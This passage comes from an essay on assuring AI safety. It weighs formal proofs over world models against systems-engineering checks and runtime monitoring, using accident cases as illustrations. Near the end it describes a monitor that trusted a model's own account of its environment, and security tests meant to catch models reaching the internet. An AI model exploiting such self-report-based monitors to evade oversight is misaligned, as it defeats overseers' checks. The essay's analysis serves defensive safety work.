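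Under D₂, the proof fails for the original program, and a good verifier would produce a counterexample in which two touchdown readings come early and the engines stop at 40 meters. This is probably what happened to Mars Polar Lander, and D₂ can be written without knowing that the legs cause false signals. With the one-line correction, the program passes.

The same model exposes a problem with another requirement, that the engines stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown. D₂ allows all three sensors to read touchdown as the lander passes 40 meters. Even the corrected program would then mark all three as bad and never stop the engines. The engineers would have to either change the design or add an assumption, such as that at least one sensor is reading correctly at that moment, and find evidence for that assumption.

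The most useful thing a proof could have added is a short list of assumptions to check against the hardware. The engineers could have started with almost no assumptions and added only those the proof needed. They could have allowed for misbehaving sensors because the sensors were already in the model, but they could not have done the same for anything the model left out. For example, a world model of one robotaxi and one dark intersection would not contain the hundreds of other cars waiting for the same remote assistants. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the safety specification, but the verifier has no way to check that it does.

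A learned world model could also be very accurate and still miss the danger. The touchdown software read each leg about 72,000 times before the 40-meter point. If a false signal covered three of those readings, a model that always predicted "no touchdown" would be right 99.996 percent of the time. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that accurate predictions alone do not show a world model to be safe. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning, actions or later updates, and Yu calls for measurements that connect a model's behavior to safety in operation.

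### What the proposal's defenders can answer

Some critics would say that the world is too complicated for an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

They first say that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. A system proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 94 percent for 60 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. The calculation is correct, but someone has to estimate ε. When the lander's legs opened above Mars, the chance of a false signal was probably well over half, but anyone who had not heard of the tests would have put it near zero.

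They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This may hold for the most alarming scenarios, but it helps little with ordinary ones. The lander's software and Uber's path prediction did harm because they predicted so little.

Their third reply is the strongest. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and in a world model those beliefs are at least written down. The lander's engineers never wrote down D₁. If they had done so in a document that others reviewed, the engineer who had tested the legs could have objected to it.

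For human behavior, they suggest including a set of possible actions and proving safety for all of them, without predicting which one a person will choose. For Überlingen, the model would let each crew either follow its TCAS advisory or keep obeying the controller. It would then be impossible to prove that the two aircraft would stay apart, because the advisories were designed to work as a pair. The designers would have learned from the failed proof that safety depended on settling which instruction had priority.

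Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory, fewer than 0.4 percent collapsed per decade. The comparison is a stronger argument for better models than for formal proof, because the improvement they describe came from understanding how bridges behave.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

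Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of computer systems, think much of the field is pursuing the wrong goal. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes "safe AI", the attempt to make a model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI". They regard making an opaque model trustworthy as intractable, and think engineers should instead treat it as an untrusted part and surround it with checks that do not depend on it.

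How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI. In a self-driving car, AI may do only the perception, and conventional software can guard much of the rest. If a system has one definite purpose, such as logistics, engineers can list the harms it could do and work out how dependable it must be. A general-purpose language model that writes programs or answers letters is harder to check, because nobody can fully specify a correct result in advance. The checks may then need AI too, and Bloomfield and Rushby want that AI to be different from the model it checks and demonstrably more reliable.

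Kroll and colleagues similarly object that a model's scores for fairness, robustness or alignment are properties of a component. The scores are necessary, but they do not establish that the system is safe. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a case where evidence did not transfer. Boeing argued to regulators that one of the airliner's new subsystems had already worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

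These objections apply much more strongly to a proof of the form N ⊢ S than to Guaranteed Safe AI. That proposal includes the surroundings from the start, and its verifier may check each output before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee would hold even if no one could interpret the AI inside. A system built that way would be using AI safely, with an unusually strict check.

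People still disagree about how much of a system's surroundings can be described mathematically. Kroll and colleagues trace disasters to rushed work, poor communication and incentives to hide risk. A world model of the lander might eventually include its legs, but it could hardly include the 60-hour weeks that left people too little time to think about them. Kroll and colleagues are also wary of safety procedures that nobody has shown to make anything safer. Hazard analysis can become such a procedure if a company fills in the tables and changes nothing.

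### Checking assumptions while the system runs

An assumption can be true when engineers write it down and become false later. For example, people might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues, who give this example, therefore want engineers to be able to monitor the relevant parts of the world model while the system is running.

A learning system might do some of this itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and also build a simpler, symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyze. As an agent gained experience, it would detect, measure and correct departures from its specification. The paper cites earlier results in which the gap between the learned model and its simpler version was measurable, but it presents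 the full proposal as a vision for future work.

Simple monitors are possible already. The table suggests some for earlier cases. Anthropic now uses something like the last one.

| Case | Assumption | A possible check | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | A leg sensor reads touchdown only on the ground | Look for touchdown readings above 40 meters | The software discards them |
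| Warsaw | Both shock absorbers are compressed on the runway | Compare them with the altimeter and the nose wheel | The spoilers rise anyway, at some risk of doing so in the air |
| San Francisco | A remote assistant answers quickly | Count the cars waiting | Cars stop asking at dark traffic lights, or Waymo keeps more cars out of the area |
| Irregular's security tests | The models cannot reach the internet | Try to open an outside connection | The test stops |

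A monitor can check only assumptions that somebody has written down, so it depends on a list like those that STPA or a cautious proof produces. It also needs a safe response when an assumption fails. A security test can stop at once, but a lander 40 meters above Mars has to keep flying on whatever information it has.

A monitor can depend on the thing it should be checking. One of Anthropic's monitors, for example, relied on Mythos 5's own description of its environment. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using different kinds of checks, which addresses this fault. A monitor that tested the network connection directly would have found it open, whatever the model wrote.
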